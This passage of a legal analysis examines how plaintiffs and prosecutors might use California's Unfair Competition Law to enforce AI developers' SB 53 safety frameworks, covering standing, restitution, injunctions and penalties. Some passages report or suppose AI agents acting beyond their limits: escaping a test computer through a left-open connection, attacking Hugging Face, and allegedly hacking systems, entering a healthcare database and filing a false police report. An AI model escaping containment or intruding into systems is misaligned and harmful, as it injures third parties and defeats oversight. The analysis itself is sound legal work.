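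In *Daro v. Superior Court* (2007), tenants sued over the sale of ownership shares in rental property, alleging that the sales broke a state law on subdivided real estate. Their losses came from losing their homes. The Court of Appeal held that these losses were not enough because the tenants had not linked them to the illegality itself. If a plaintiff would have suffered the same harm even if the defendant had obeyed the law, the violation did not cause the harm.

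This standard is hard to meet for framework breaches, because a court must work out what would have happened if the developer had followed its framework, and a framework usually leaves the developer a lot of choice. For example, a developer may promise to test a model without promising to withhold it if it does badly. If the developer would have released the same model on the same day after running the test, skipping the test may not have caused anyone to lose money or property.

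The effects of these rules vary by plaintiff in the earlier hypothetical, where a developer releases a model without running a cybersecurity test that its framework requires.

### The subscriber

The subscriber has paid the developer $200 over ten months, but not all of that money can have been lost as a result of the breach. If the developer released the untested model at the start of the eighth month, the subscriber made the first seven payments, worth $140, before the breach. At most, the breach cost the subscriber the last three payments, or $60. That is easily enough for standing if the subscriber can connect those payments to the breach.

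A subscriber could try to establish standing under *Kwikset* by pleading that they read the promise to test, or an advertisement or news report repeating it, that they chose this developer partly because of it, and that they would have canceled or paid less if they had known the developer had skipped the test. But few people read a frontier AI framework before buying a chatbot subscription. *Tobacco II* excuses plaintiffs from identifying particular advertisements when a campaign was long and widespread, but a technical document on a company's website is not much like decades of cigarette advertising. A subscriber who works in computer security and compared several frameworks before choosing would make a much better plaintiff than one who learned of the framework from a lawyer.

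Customers have an easier time suing over more ordinary features. In a proposed class action over how much usage top-tier Claude subscriptions include, a federal magistrate judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let a narrowed version of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Buyers of an expensive plan plainly care how much they can use it, but a safety-minded subscriber would have to persuade the court that they cared just as much about testing.

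The subscriber could instead try to avoid having to prove reliance by arguing that the developer should not have been selling the model at all. *Steroid Hormone Product Cases* (2010) gives this argument some support. A customer had bought a supplement that allegedly contained a substance the store could not lawfully sell without a prescription. The Court of Appeal let the customer pursue a UCL claim for the money spent on it without proving that each buyer had relied on a statement about its legality. If a framework forbids release before testing, releasing the untested model is the violation, and the subscriber paid for something the developer was not yet allowed to offer.

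But the AI developer, unlike the store, could have made its sale legal by running the test first. It would argue, citing *Daro*, that the model would have passed and that the subscriber would have made the same three payments for the same service. The subscriber would need evidence that the model would have failed, or at least that testing would have delayed the release. Even then, a subscription usually includes older models, and the subscriber might have kept paying for those.

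For these reasons, the subscriber should plead reliance if they honestly can. Someone who uses only the free version has an even harder claim, because they have paid nothing and would have to identify some other economic loss.

### The hacked company

The company that spent $400,000 on repairs has by far the largest loss, and repair bills are clearly lost money. The company does not have to be a customer, and it does not need to have read the framework if it bases its claim on the developer's duty to comply with it.

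It could also count the time its own engineers spent responding to the attack. In *Aetna*, Evans cited two decisions from other courts that treated the hours salaried employees spent dealing with a defective computer system as a financial loss. Those cases concerned damages for breach of contract and misrepresentation, not UCL standing, but their reasoning applies easily to standing too.

Causation is where the company would struggle. It would have to allege facts supporting each step in a chain of events:

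1. The skipped test would have revealed that the model could carry out such an attack.
2. The framework would then have required the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard.
3. The delay or safeguard would have prevented this attack.

The second step might be simple if the framework specified a safeguard for every model that failed, and the third might be simple if it required the developer to keep a dangerous model off the internet. Many commitments are looser. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows "holistic judgment" for some decisions. If the developer could have used such a judgment to release the model despite a bad result, the company might have been hacked even if the developer had complied perfectly.

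A different breach could make the causal chain much shorter. Suppose the framework requires the developer to run risky tests only on computers disconnected from the internet, and an employee leaves one connected. An AI agent escapes through that connection and attacks the company. Following the framework would have prevented the attack, and the company would not need to guess what a test would have shown. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, would look for a commitment of this kind.

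Who directed the attack also matters. If a criminal used the model, the developer would say that the criminal caused the loss, an argument it could not make if the model acted without instructions. In negligence cases, courts often ask whether an injury was close enough to the defendant's conduct to make the defendant responsible, a requirement called proximate cause. Evans gave reasons for doubting that section 17204 includes this requirement but did not decide the point. A company attacked by a criminal would want the court to ask only whether the attack would have happened without the breach. Even if proximate cause does apply, the company could answer that the cybersecurity test was supposed to guard against exactly this kind of criminal misuse.

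The company's best evidence of causation would probably be in the developer's own records, such as messages about why employees skipped the test, results of later tests, and reports on what happened when earlier models failed. To get far enough in the suit to demand those records, the company could cite a public system card showing that the developer added safeguards to the last model that failed the same test.

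### The competitor

A rival developer might also want to sue. Suppose it spends $2 million on the same kind of cybersecurity test because its own framework requires one, and the testing delays its new model by three weeks. The developer that skipped the test releases its model first and wins a $5 million contract that both companies were competing for.

The rival would have had to spend the $2 million on the test even if every other developer in California had complied with SB 53. The expense resulted from SB 53 and the rival's own framework, not from someone else's breach. Under *Daro*, compliance costs alone are therefore the weakest loss it could plead, even though it may feel that the money is its loss because it paid to follow the law while the other company did not.

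The lost contract is a much stronger basis for standing. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar theory at the pleading stage in *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013). A lawyer who helped people clear their criminal records alleged that an online competitor was practicing law without a license. The lawyer had never done business with the competitor, but claimed to have lost income, cut prices and paid more for advertising because the competitor was operating illegally.

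An AI company would likewise have to plead that it lost customers, had to lower its prices, or spent extra on marketing. It should identify the lost customers if it can. Under *Clayworth*, the company could seek an injunction even though it never paid the other developer anything.

The rival would have the most trouble proving why the customer chose the other product. A business might prefer a model because it writes better code, costs less or already works with the company's software. A few million dollars saved on testing is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so the saving probably did not determine the price. The rival would have a stronger argument if the customer had a deadline and chose the only new model available before it, because the three-week head start could then have decided the contract. The rival would still have to show that testing would have taken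 long enough for it to catch up.

The rival should avoid basing its suit on the ban on false statements if it has another choice. It probably did not believe the other developer's safety claims, and it certainly did not buy anything because of them. Federal trial courts have disagreed about whether a competitor can sue based on its customers' mistaken beliefs instead of its own. A suit based on the duty to comply with the framework avoids that dispute.

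### When an organization's own time counts

A watchdog group usually has none of these losses. It hasn't bought a subscription because of the framework, nobody has hacked it, and it doesn't sell models. It has spent staff time responding to the breach, and the court in *Aetna* considered whether that counts as lost money or property.

The California Medical Association, a doctors' organization, objected to a policy that the health insurer Aetna used to discourage referrals to providers outside its network. Under the policy, Aetna could act against doctors who kept making these referrals after a warning. The association believed that this interfered with doctors' medical judgment, while Aetna said it was only encouraging the use of in-network providers.

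The association's staff investigated the policy, wrote a three-page guide for doctors, helped members in disputes with Aetna and asked two state regulators to step in. Its general counsel estimated that this took 200 to 250 hours, at least some of which would otherwise have gone to other services for members. The association sued in 2012, at least two years after it first learned of the policy.

Aetna won in the trial court and the Court of Appeal because the policy applied to doctors, not to the association. Under Proposition 64, an organization cannot base its standing on its members' losses. The Court of Appeal also thought that responding to the policy was the sort of work the association always did for doctors.

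The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Evans reasoned that every organization has limited resources, so when it moves employees to a new project, it loses the value of the work they would have done instead, even if their salaries stay the same. The organization itself suffers this loss, separately from any loss to its members.

Under the decision, the organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, it must be responding to what it perceives as unfair competition that threatens the mission, and its spending must be independent of the lawsuit. Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Ruling Suggests Easier Opportunities To Create Organizational Standing* called the ruling a blueprint for the facts that an organization should plead. Meeting these conditions lets an organization sue but doesn't mean it will win. The association had shown only a genuine factual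 dispute about its losses, and the court expressed no view on whether Aetna's policy was illegal.

Spending on a lawsuit cannot count as lost money, because anyone could then meet the requirement by hiring a lawyer. Proposition 64's supporters were trying to stop people with no other connection to a dispute from suing that way. Money spent preparing to sue is excluded for the same reason, even if an organization spends it months before filing.

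Investigations are harder to classify. The opinion discusses a case brought by the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which had campaigned for California's ban on foie gras and found that a restaurant was still serving it. The group hired an investigator to eat there and spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce the ban. The Court of Appeal held that it had standing. But in *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service*, decided the same year, the Court of Appeal refused to find standing based on money spent on an investigation to produce evidence for litigation, according to Midpage's summary of *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* Standing therefore depends more on the purpose of an investigation than on what the investigators did.

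The watchdog in the hypothetical has spent $30,000 of staff time. If it divides the total by activity, its position might look like this:

| Activity | Cost | Does it count toward standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a public guide to the risks of the untested model | $8,000 | Probably, if staff put off other work to write it |
| Urging the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to act | $4,000 | Probably, because the medical association's letters to regulators were similar |
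| Comparing the model's system card with the framework | $10,000 | Yes if the purpose was to inform the public, but not if it was to gather evidence for a suit |
| Planning the suit and drafting the complaint | $8,000 | No |

Losing the last two items would not matter much, because $12,000 is far more than a trifle. The watchdog would have more trouble showing that it diverted any resources. If its staff read every new system card, they would have spent the time on this one whether or not the developer had broken its promise. It should plead which projects it delayed, who worked on the response and when the work began. A calendar showing that two employees postponed a report on another company would be more persuasive than a general statement that the staff were busy.

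Aetna argued that its policy had not caused the medical association's spending, which was the association's own choice. The court rejected this argument because the association had spent the time in response to the policy. A watchdog could answer the same objection in the same way. It would have to show only that the breach threatened its mission and led it to redirect its staff, not that the untested model hurt anyone or that the test would have revealed a danger. Causation is therefore easier to prove for the watchdog than for the company that lost $400,000, which is an odd result for a law that voters passed to restrict suits by people without real injuries.

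The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI came out of this kind of work, and there is no sign that the group did it only to prepare a suit. OpenAI would ask what the group had given up, since the group's usual work is checking whether AI companies keep their promises. That alone would not defeat the group's standing, because the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Aetna*, but the group would still need to show that its staff would otherwise have done something else.

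The theory has limits. Evans wrote that the ruling covered only organizations and left open whether an individual could count unpaid personal time as a loss. A journalist or researcher who spent a weekend studying a framework therefore could not assume that the time would count. A group founded after the breach in order to sue over it would not have a preexisting mission.

*Aetna* also relied partly on federal cases about organizations that redirect their resources. The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view of those cases in 2024, holding that an organization cannot create federal standing merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct. A developer could ask the California Supreme Court to reconsider *Aetna* in light of that ruling. Until that court does so, California's lower courts have to follow *Aetna* on the meaning of section 17204.

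### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

A case filed in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026, could test how far *Aetna* extends to AI. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four nonprofits sued under the UCL to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

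The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The complaint lists two entities for OpenAI (the company and its foundation) and two for SpaceX.

The complaint begins with the Hugging Face attack and then describes other incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database without permission, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The nonprofits also quote the companies' own warnings about AI and argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

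To establish standing, the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by each company's models, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported that attorneys were cautious about whether anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened. The nonprofits claim to have already lost staff time, which is the kind of injury that *Aetna* recognizes, so they don't need the court to treat a possible disaster as their economic loss.

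Each group would still need to show that the companies' conduct threatens its mission. The Alliance for Secure AI should be able to do that fairly easily. Heat Initiative is best known for campaigning on children's safety online, so the defendants could ask how a hacked library or a false police report disrupted its work. Public Citizen works on many subjects and would have to show that it set some of that work aside. If only some of the groups have standing, the case could presumably continue with those.

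The claim also needs to connect the spending to each company. An organization that wrote a single report on the dangers of frontier AI might struggle to divide the cost among five defendants. It does not have to calculate exact shares, since *Kwikset* does not require a precise figure, but Meta could argue that the groups would have spent the same time if Meta had never built a model. The nonprofits' reference to harms from "each" company suggests they anticipated this argument.

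The suit does not appear to be based on SB 53. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, describes the claim as one about business practices that create a public nuisance. Swenson describes alleged harm to public health and interference with the use of property, including computer systems. These allegations closely resemble California's legal definition of a nuisance. Neither account mentions SB 53 or a company's failure to follow its framework.

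A nuisance claim is practical because it lets the nonprofits make one main argument against all five companies. A claim based on SB 53 would require them to find a separate breach by each one, since each company wrote its own framework. Nuisance also suits the nonprofits' aims, because they object to the development of these systems even if the companies keep every promise. SB 53 permits a developer to build a frontier model as long as it follows the act's rules.

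A UCL claim based on public nuisance raises a separate standing problem. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue directly over a public nuisance only if it has caused them special injury. The defendants could argue that the nonprofits are using the UCL to avoid that condition, much as the plaintiffs in the chemical-warning cases tried to avoid a notice requirement. The nonprofits would reply that Proposition 64 already sets the conditions for a UCL suit and that they meet them. A plaintiff borrowing SB 53 would not face this argument, because the act sets no special-injury rule for private suits.

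No court appears to have ruled on the groups' request for an order, which Dino (2026) described in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* five days after they filed. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the companies challenge standing, the judge will have to decide whether responding to AI incidents is similar enough to responding to Aetna's policy to give the groups standing. A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts, but an appellate decision in the groups' favor would help any watchdog that later sued over a framework breach.

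## What could a successful private plaintiff obtain?

With standing, the watchdog in the hypothetical could sue over the skipped cybersecurity test, but it would not recover the $30,000 it spent even if it won. The UCL offers private plaintiffs only restitution and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something).

Both remedies come from section 17203 of the Business and Professions Code. As Counsel Stack reproduces it, the section lets a court make orders that "may be necessary to prevent" unfair competition or to restore money or property that a business may have acquired through it. The section doesn't mention damages, the usual payment for a loss, and only public prosecutors can collect the UCL's civil penalties.

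The California Supreme Court explained in *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products Co.* (2000) that the UCL excludes damages because the legislature wanted a streamlined way to stop unfair practices, and working out each victim's damages would make these cases much more complicated. The limit also balances the UCL's easy standard of liability. A plaintiff usually doesn't have to prove that the business meant any harm, so if the UCL offered damages, plaintiffs would have little reason to bring negligence or contract claims, which are harder to prove.

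### Money the developer never received

The main case on the limits of restitution arose from South Korea's purchase of a military radar system in the 1990s from an American company, Loral. A Canadian competitor had bid about $50 million less, and Korean officials had judged its equipment far superior, but Loral's agent allegedly won the contract with bribes and sexual favors. Korea Supply Company, which represented the Canadian bidder, lost an expected commission of more than $30 million. It sued under the UCL, borrowing the federal law against bribing foreign officials, and asked for Loral's profits.

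In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that Korea Supply could not recover Loral's profits even if its allegations were true. South Korea had paid Loral, so giving the profits to Korea Supply would not return money that Korea Supply had once held. Korea Supply also had no vested interest in the money, meaning a settled right to it, because its commission had depended on the Canadian company it represented winning the contract.

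Korea Supply wanted what lawyers call "nonrestitutionary disgorgement", which means taking a wrongdoer's profits without returning them to the people who lost them. Private plaintiffs cannot get this remedy. The court worried that any number of people could claim the same profits, which might leave little for South Korea, the customer that had paid. The Attorney General, however, can seek disgorgement under a law that Steptoe (2024) dates to October 2023.

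The rival developer in the hypothetical is in much the same position as Korea Supply. It lost a $5 million contract to the developer that skipped the test, but it cannot recover that money, which came from the customer. It also cannot claim whatever the other developer saved by not testing. Severson & Werson describe a similar result for an optometrist who accused a chain of optical stores of gaining market share by breaking state laws.

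A court can order restitution only of money or property that the plaintiff lost and the defendant acquired. The hacked company cannot recover its $400,000 as restitution because that money went to the people who repaired its systems. To recover it, the company would need another kind of claim, such as negligence. If the company also subscribed to the developer's chatbot, it might recover part of its subscription fees as restitution. The watchdog cannot recover its $30,000 as restitution because that money went to its own staff.

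A plaintiff can sometimes get restitution of money they never received. Rosalba Cortez worked ten-hour days in a factory that did not pay overtime. The court in *Cortez* reasoned that wages belong to employees once they have earned them, so an order to pay the overtime was restitution.

Few framework breaches would leave the developer owing someone money in this way, but some could. Suppose a framework promises $5,000 to any outside researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model's safeguards, and the developer refuses to pay a researcher who finds one. The researcher has arguably earned the $5,000, as Cortez had earned the overtime. A testing firm that merely hoped the developer would hire it to run the skipped test would be more like Korea Supply.

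### How much the subscriber could get back

The subscriber paid the developer, so restitution is at least possible. The usual amount is the price the customer paid minus the value of what they received. If 10% of the price was for the promised testing, the subscriber overpaid by $2 on each $20 monthly payment, or $20 on the total of $200.

That calculation assumes the developer was breaking its promise for all ten months. If only the last three payments came after the breach, the overpayment falls to $6.

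The subscriber would also have to prove the 10%. The simplest evidence would be a similar service that costs $18 a month without the testing promise. If that service also costs $20, the developer will argue that the promise added nothing to the price. The developer's pricing research might help, as might a price cut after customers learned about the breach. In a class action over the labels on Bumble Bee products, the plaintiff proved how much she had spent but offered no prices for comparable products or other evidence of a premium. Her restitution claim failed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Judge Koh Tosses Restitution and Disgorgement Claims in Bumble Bee Class Action*.

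Even a real price difference may not prove much if the products differ in other ways. In *In re Vioxx Class Cases* (2009), patients alleged that they had overpaid for a painkiller because it was less safe than its manufacturer, Merck, had claimed. They wanted the difference between its price and that of naproxen, a cheaper generic. The California Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that this comparison did not work for a whole class. Some patients could not tolerate naproxen, and most Vioxx users switched to a closer substitute after Merck withdrew the drug. An AI developer would similarly point out that its chatbot writes better code or allows more usage than the $18 one.

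A plaintiff could use a survey to try to isolate the value of safety, but this failed for the smokers who had won the right to continue their class action in *Tobacco II*. After a ten-week trial over Marlboro Lights, the judge found that Philip Morris had advertised them deceptively. The smokers' expert had asked 652 people to choose between imaginary cigarettes and concluded that the supposed health advantage accounted for 40.8% of what smokers had spent. The smokers' economist conceded an error, and correcting it reduced the figure to 22.8%. The results were also odd, since more than 81% of participants seemed to prefer paying a higher price.

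The judge rejected the survey and awarded no restitution, and the Court of Appeal affirmed in *In re Tobacco Cases II* (2015). The judge also ordered Trina Watton, the smoker representing the class, to pay $764,552.73 of Philip Morris's costs. A person considering leading a class action over a $20 overpayment therefore has good reason to find out beforehand who will pay the costs if it fails.

The smokers had also asked for a full refund. The court refused because they had received some value from the cigarettes, and a court cannot award restitution solely to deter misconduct, however bad. It cited an earlier case in which a car dealer's unlawful pricing had added about $30 in sales tax to a customer's bill. The trial judge had ordered the dealer to refund everything the affected customers had paid for their cars, but the Court of Appeal reversed.

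A subscriber who kept using the chatbot after the breach is therefore unlikely to get back the last $60, let alone the whole $200. The best argument for a full refund, taken from the steroid supplement case, is that the developer had no right to sell the untested model. The developer would answer that the subscriber still got three months of useful service. It could cite Gordon Rees' summary of *M&F Fishing, Inc. v. Sea-Pac Insurance Managers, Inc.*, in which insurance buyers could not recover their premiums because they had already received the benefit of the coverage. But that insurance was lawful, so the case does not settle what happens when the sale itself is illegal.

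### When a class action becomes worthwhile

Few lawyers would bring a case for one person's $20, so the subscriber would probably need to sue on behalf of a class. The other class members would not have to prove reliance, but the plaintiff would need evidence of a measurable loss across the class. Since few members will have read the framework, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer's reputation for testing raised the price for everyone.

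Suppose lawyers would have to spend $3 million on the case and would receive a third of any recovery. They would need to recover $9 million to break even. With a 10% premium, the numbers are as follows.

| Payments affected | Restitution per subscriber | Total for 1 million subscribers | Subscribers needed to reach $9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, worth $200 | $20 | $20 million | 450,000 |
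| The last three, worth $60 | $6 | $6 million | 1.5 million |

These figures assume that the plaintiffs win and that no arbitration clause keeps subscribers out of the class. If the lawyers expect only a one-in-three chance of winning, they need three times as many subscribers, or 4.5 million in the second row.

Another problem is what happens to the $6 that some subscribers never claim. In *Kraus v. Trinity Management Services, Inc.* (2000), tenants sued San Francisco landlords over unlawful charges without a certified class. The trial judge ordered the landlords to give up nearly $900,000 and put whatever they could not return to tenants into a fund for tenants' rights. The California Supreme Court held that the UCL did not authorize such a fund in a suit without a certified class. It told the trial judge to make the landlords find and repay each former tenant whose money they had unlawfully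 kept after the tenant moved out early.

Since Proposition 64, a private plaintiff who wants restitution for other people has had to meet the requirements for a class action. California law allows these funds in class actions, but a fund only determines where unclaimed money goes. It does not entitle the class to the developer's profits, as the court explained in *In re Tobacco Cases II*. An AI company should also have less trouble than a landlord finding its customers, because it has their billing records and could credit $6 to each account.

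### What a court could order the developer to do

The hacked company, the rival and the watchdog have no claim to restitution, so they could ask only for an injunction. *Clayworth* established that a plaintiff can seek an injunction without being entitled to restitution. An injunction would do more for safety than a $6 refund if it made the developer run the test.

The plaintiff should ask for a specific order, because an order merely to obey SB 53 would add little to the statute and leave the parties arguing over what the framework requires. The table gives examples of more useful orders.

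| Breach | Possible order | How the developer might avoid the order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer released a model without a promised test | Run the test by a set date, and test each new model for as long as the framework requires it | Run the test and show that it will test future models |
| A transparency report has no summary of a risk assessment | Publish the summary within 14 days | Publish it before the judge rules |
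| The developer is about to release a model before finishing a required assessment | Hold the release until the assessment is complete | Finish the assessment, or change the framework first |

Whether a judge can order a developer to delay a release depends on the framework's wording. If the framework requires an assessment before release, releasing the model without one is a breach, and the judge can order the developer to wait. If the framework only promises regular assessments, the plaintiff has little basis for delaying any particular model. If the model is already on the market, the judge might let customers keep using it while the developer completes the missing assessment.

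A judge who finds a violation does not have to grant an injunction. In *Cortez*, the trial judge refused one because the employer had believed in good faith that it was exempt from the overtime rule, and changed its schedule as soon as it learned otherwise. OpenAI has called a disputed passage of its framework ambiguous, and could make a similar argument if a court rejected its reading. Good faith should be a weaker defense against a claim for restitution. Justice Werdegar wrote in a separate opinion that a business normally should not keep money from an unlawful practice just because the violation was unintentional.

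A plaintiff trying to stop a release would need a preliminary injunction, because a trial could come too late. The tobacco suit began in 1997 and did not reach trial until 2013, and an AI developer would replace its model many times in such a period. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial after weighing the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer. SB 53 makes this early relief easier for whistleblowers, who need to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, but it has no such rule for UCL plaintiffs.

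### How a developer could make an injunction unnecessary

An injunction is meant to prevent future violations, so a court will refuse one if the violation is unlikely to continue or recur. In *Vioxx*, an injunction was no longer at issue because Merck had withdrawn the drug. The UCL Practitioner's *UCL injunctive relief opinion from earlier this year* (2016) reports that the Court of Appeal found no basis for an injunction in an age discrimination suit against Farmers Insurance, partly because the plaintiff no longer worked for the company.

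The AI developer could run the skipped test after the plaintiff sues and argue that the dispute is over. U-Haul made a similar argument when Robinson, a former dealer, challenged a clause that barred its dealers from working with competitors. U-Haul said it had voluntarily stopped enforcing the clause in California, but the Court of Appeal still upheld a permanent injunction, as The UCL Practitioner's *Another new opinion on UCL injunctive relief* (2016) reported. Severson & Werson explain that U-Haul could have resumed its old policy, which affected 1,000 dealers.

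*Defendant moots claim by ending activity in a way that would require government consent to restart* (Tushnet, 2021) describes a case that ended differently. The defendants had left the Free File Program, the Internal Revenue Service's free tax filing program, and could not return without applying to the agency. The court therefore found the request for an injunction moot, meaning that no live dispute remained.

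An AI developer's position is closer to U-Haul's because it can skip another test without anyone's permission. It also keeps releasing new models and could break the same commitment with each one. A judge might be satisfied if the developer had tested its next two models on time and changed its release process so that staff could not launch a model without a test result.

The developer might also argue that an injunction is pointless because SB 53 already requires it to follow its framework. Philip Morris won on a similar point because a federal court order and a federal statute already barred it from calling cigarettes "Lights". But Philip Morris had removed the word, and the new prohibitions kept it from using the word again. The AI developer skipped the test even though SB 53 was already in force.

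The developer could more effectively escape a court order to run the test by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows at any time. Once the developer removes the promise to run the test, skipping the test no longer breaches the framework, and a judge would have little basis for enforcing a promise that SB 53 allowed the developer to withdraw.

This is a major weakness of using the UCL to enforce SB 53, because a plaintiff could prove the breach and still not get the safeguard restored. However, the developer's framework must still cover the ten required subjects, and revising it would not remove the duty to publish transparency reports. The developer would also have to publish a justification for dropping a cybersecurity test during a lawsuit, which could be embarrassing enough that running the test would be easier. The subscriber could still seek restitution for payments made before the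 change, since a court can award restitution without an injunction.

### Following the framework and stopping development

The four nonprofits suing AI companies want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. An injunction based on SB 53 would usually be much narrower, because the judge could order only what was necessary to prevent the breach. If a developer violates the law by releasing a model before running a promised test, it can release the model once it has run the test and taken any further steps its framework requires.

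The order could still stop development temporarily if the developer had promised to stop. For example, a framework might commit the company to pause training whenever a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, until adequate safeguards are ready. If the company kept training such a model without the safeguards, a judge could order it to pause. The pause would end when the company met the conditions in its framework, and developers with weaker frameworks could continue training.

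### Attorneys' fees and the time limit

The UCL does not provide for attorneys' fees, and SB 53 provides them only for whistleblowers. A UCL plaintiff can instead ask for fees under section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure. To qualify, the plaintiff must have enforced an important public right and obtained a significant benefit for the public or a large group of people. The court also considers whether private enforcement was necessary and whether its cost was out of proportion to the plaintiff's own financial stake.

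Robinson received more than $800,000 in fees for the suit against U-Haul, according to Covington's *California Appeals Court Affirms* (2016). The watchdog would be a good candidate for such an award, because it would get no money from winning and an order to test new models could protect many people. It would have a weaker claim to fees if it only got the developer to add a missing line to a transparency report. The hacked company could have more trouble getting fees if it also sued in negligence to recover its $400,000, since the developer would argue that the company had enough reason to sue without a fee award.

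A developer that complies just before judgment may still have to pay the plaintiff's attorney's fees. California courts can award these fees when a lawsuit prompts the defendant to change its conduct without a court order, as long as the suit had merit and the plaintiff reasonably tried to settle before filing. A watchdog should therefore write to the developer before suing, explain the breach and ask it to run the test.

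Section 17208 gives plaintiffs four years to sue. *Cortez* held that this period applies to every UCL claim, even if the borrowed statute has a shorter one. The plaintiff in that case therefore had four years to bring a UCL claim over unpaid overtime, although the ordinary limit for an overtime claim was three. The period normally starts when the plaintiff has a complete claim, which for the subscriber would be the first payment after the breach. Because SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, no UCL claim based on it will expire before January 2030.

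A plaintiff may learn only years later, from a developer's internal records, that the developer skipped a test. UCL claims ordinarily have a four-year time limit, but the California Supreme Court held in 2013 that the usual exceptions to when a limitation period starts can apply to them. A plaintiff could therefore ask the court to count from the date they discovered the breach or should have discovered it. SB 53's requirement to keep unredacted documents for five years would help, because the records would have to be kept for a year beyond the ordinary limit.

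## Could public prosecutors use this route more easily?

Public prosecutors avoid the biggest problems that private plaintiffs face under the UCL. They don't need to have lost money, and they can collect penalties for a past breach even if the developer has since run the test it skipped or dropped that test from its framework. But local prosecutors face another problem, because only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalty.

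### Who can sue on the public's behalf

Section 17204 lets several kinds of official sue in the name of the people of California:

- the Attorney General;
- any district attorney, the chief prosecutor of a county;
- the city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people, such as Los Angeles and San Diego;
- the county counsel, a county's civil lawyer, in any county that contains a city of that size;
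- full-time city prosecutors elsewhere, if the district attorney consents.

Other county counsels can sue only over violations of county ordinances, and only with the district attorney's agreement. Section 17206 lets the same officials seek civil penalties.

The requirement to have lost money or property applies only to private plaintiffs. When voters adopted it in Proposition 64, they also declared that only the Attorney General and local public officials should sue on behalf of the general public.

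If a prosecutor can borrow SB 53, proving that the developer violated it is enough for a penalty. In the hypothetical case of the skipped cybersecurity test, a district attorney would not need to find a subscriber who had read the framework or prove that the test would have prevented the hack.

Prosecutors also have a better chance of proving a violation. The Attorney General and district attorneys can issue investigative subpoenas before filing suit, whereas a private plaintiff usually needs a viable complaint before seeing a company's internal records.

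Local officials have already used the unlawful prong against AI businesses. In 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of websites that used AI to make nude images of real people without their consent. He based the unlawful-prong claim on state and federal laws against such images. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so its City Attorney would be an obvious candidate to bring a case over a safety framework.

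### How the violations add up

The UCL's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation and SB 53's is $1 million, so a prosecutor would need 400 UCL violations to match the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. Whether a prosecutor can reach 400 depends on what the judge counts as a violation.

Suppose the developer sells the untested model for 90 days to 1 million subscribers in California.

| What the judge counts as a violation | Number of violations | Maximum UCL penalty |
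|---|---|---|
| The release of the model | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day the model was on sale | 90 | $225,000 |
| Each subscriber who paid for it | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California courts have no single method of counting violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia salespeople who misled families, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false sales pitch. It was applying the state's false-advertising law, which also sets its penalty per violation. When several district attorneys sued the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted days and imposed about $6.8 million in penalties, which the Court of Appeal upheld in 2017.

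The largest totals come from counting individual communications. In a suit over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted more than 275,000 violations of the UCL and the false-advertising law, at $1,250 each, for a total of almost $344 million. In 2022 the Court of Appeal reduced it to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales representatives said in conversations with doctors.

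A developer that skipped a test would argue that it made one decision and so committed one violation. The prosecutor would answer that each sale to a subscriber was a separate violation because the developer had no right to release the model. This argument works only if the framework forbids release before testing, and even then a judge might count violations by day or by model instead. Counting by customer is easier to justify if the developer also told customers it had run the test, because each customer would have received a false statement.

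A $2.5 billion judgment for one missing test is unlikely. Section 17206 requires the judge to impose a penalty for each violation, but the judge sets the amount after considering factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and the defendant's wealth. The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines. But even a $5 penalty for each of a million violations would total $5 million, five times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

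SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations either. If a judge treated each of the 90 days as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $90 million. The Attorney General can also ask for both penalties, because section 17205 makes the UCL's remedies cumulative. A judge might reduce one to account for the other.

Prosecutors can seek injunctions too. If the developer intentionally violates one, section 17207 allows a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

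### Whether a district attorney can borrow SB 53

A district attorney who based a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53 would seek the UCL's penalty. On the literal reading that helps private plaintiffs, the word "only" limits who can recover SB 53's own penalty and does not limit the UCL's remedies. Section 17206 lets district attorneys recover UCL penalties, and SB 53 does not mention that section.

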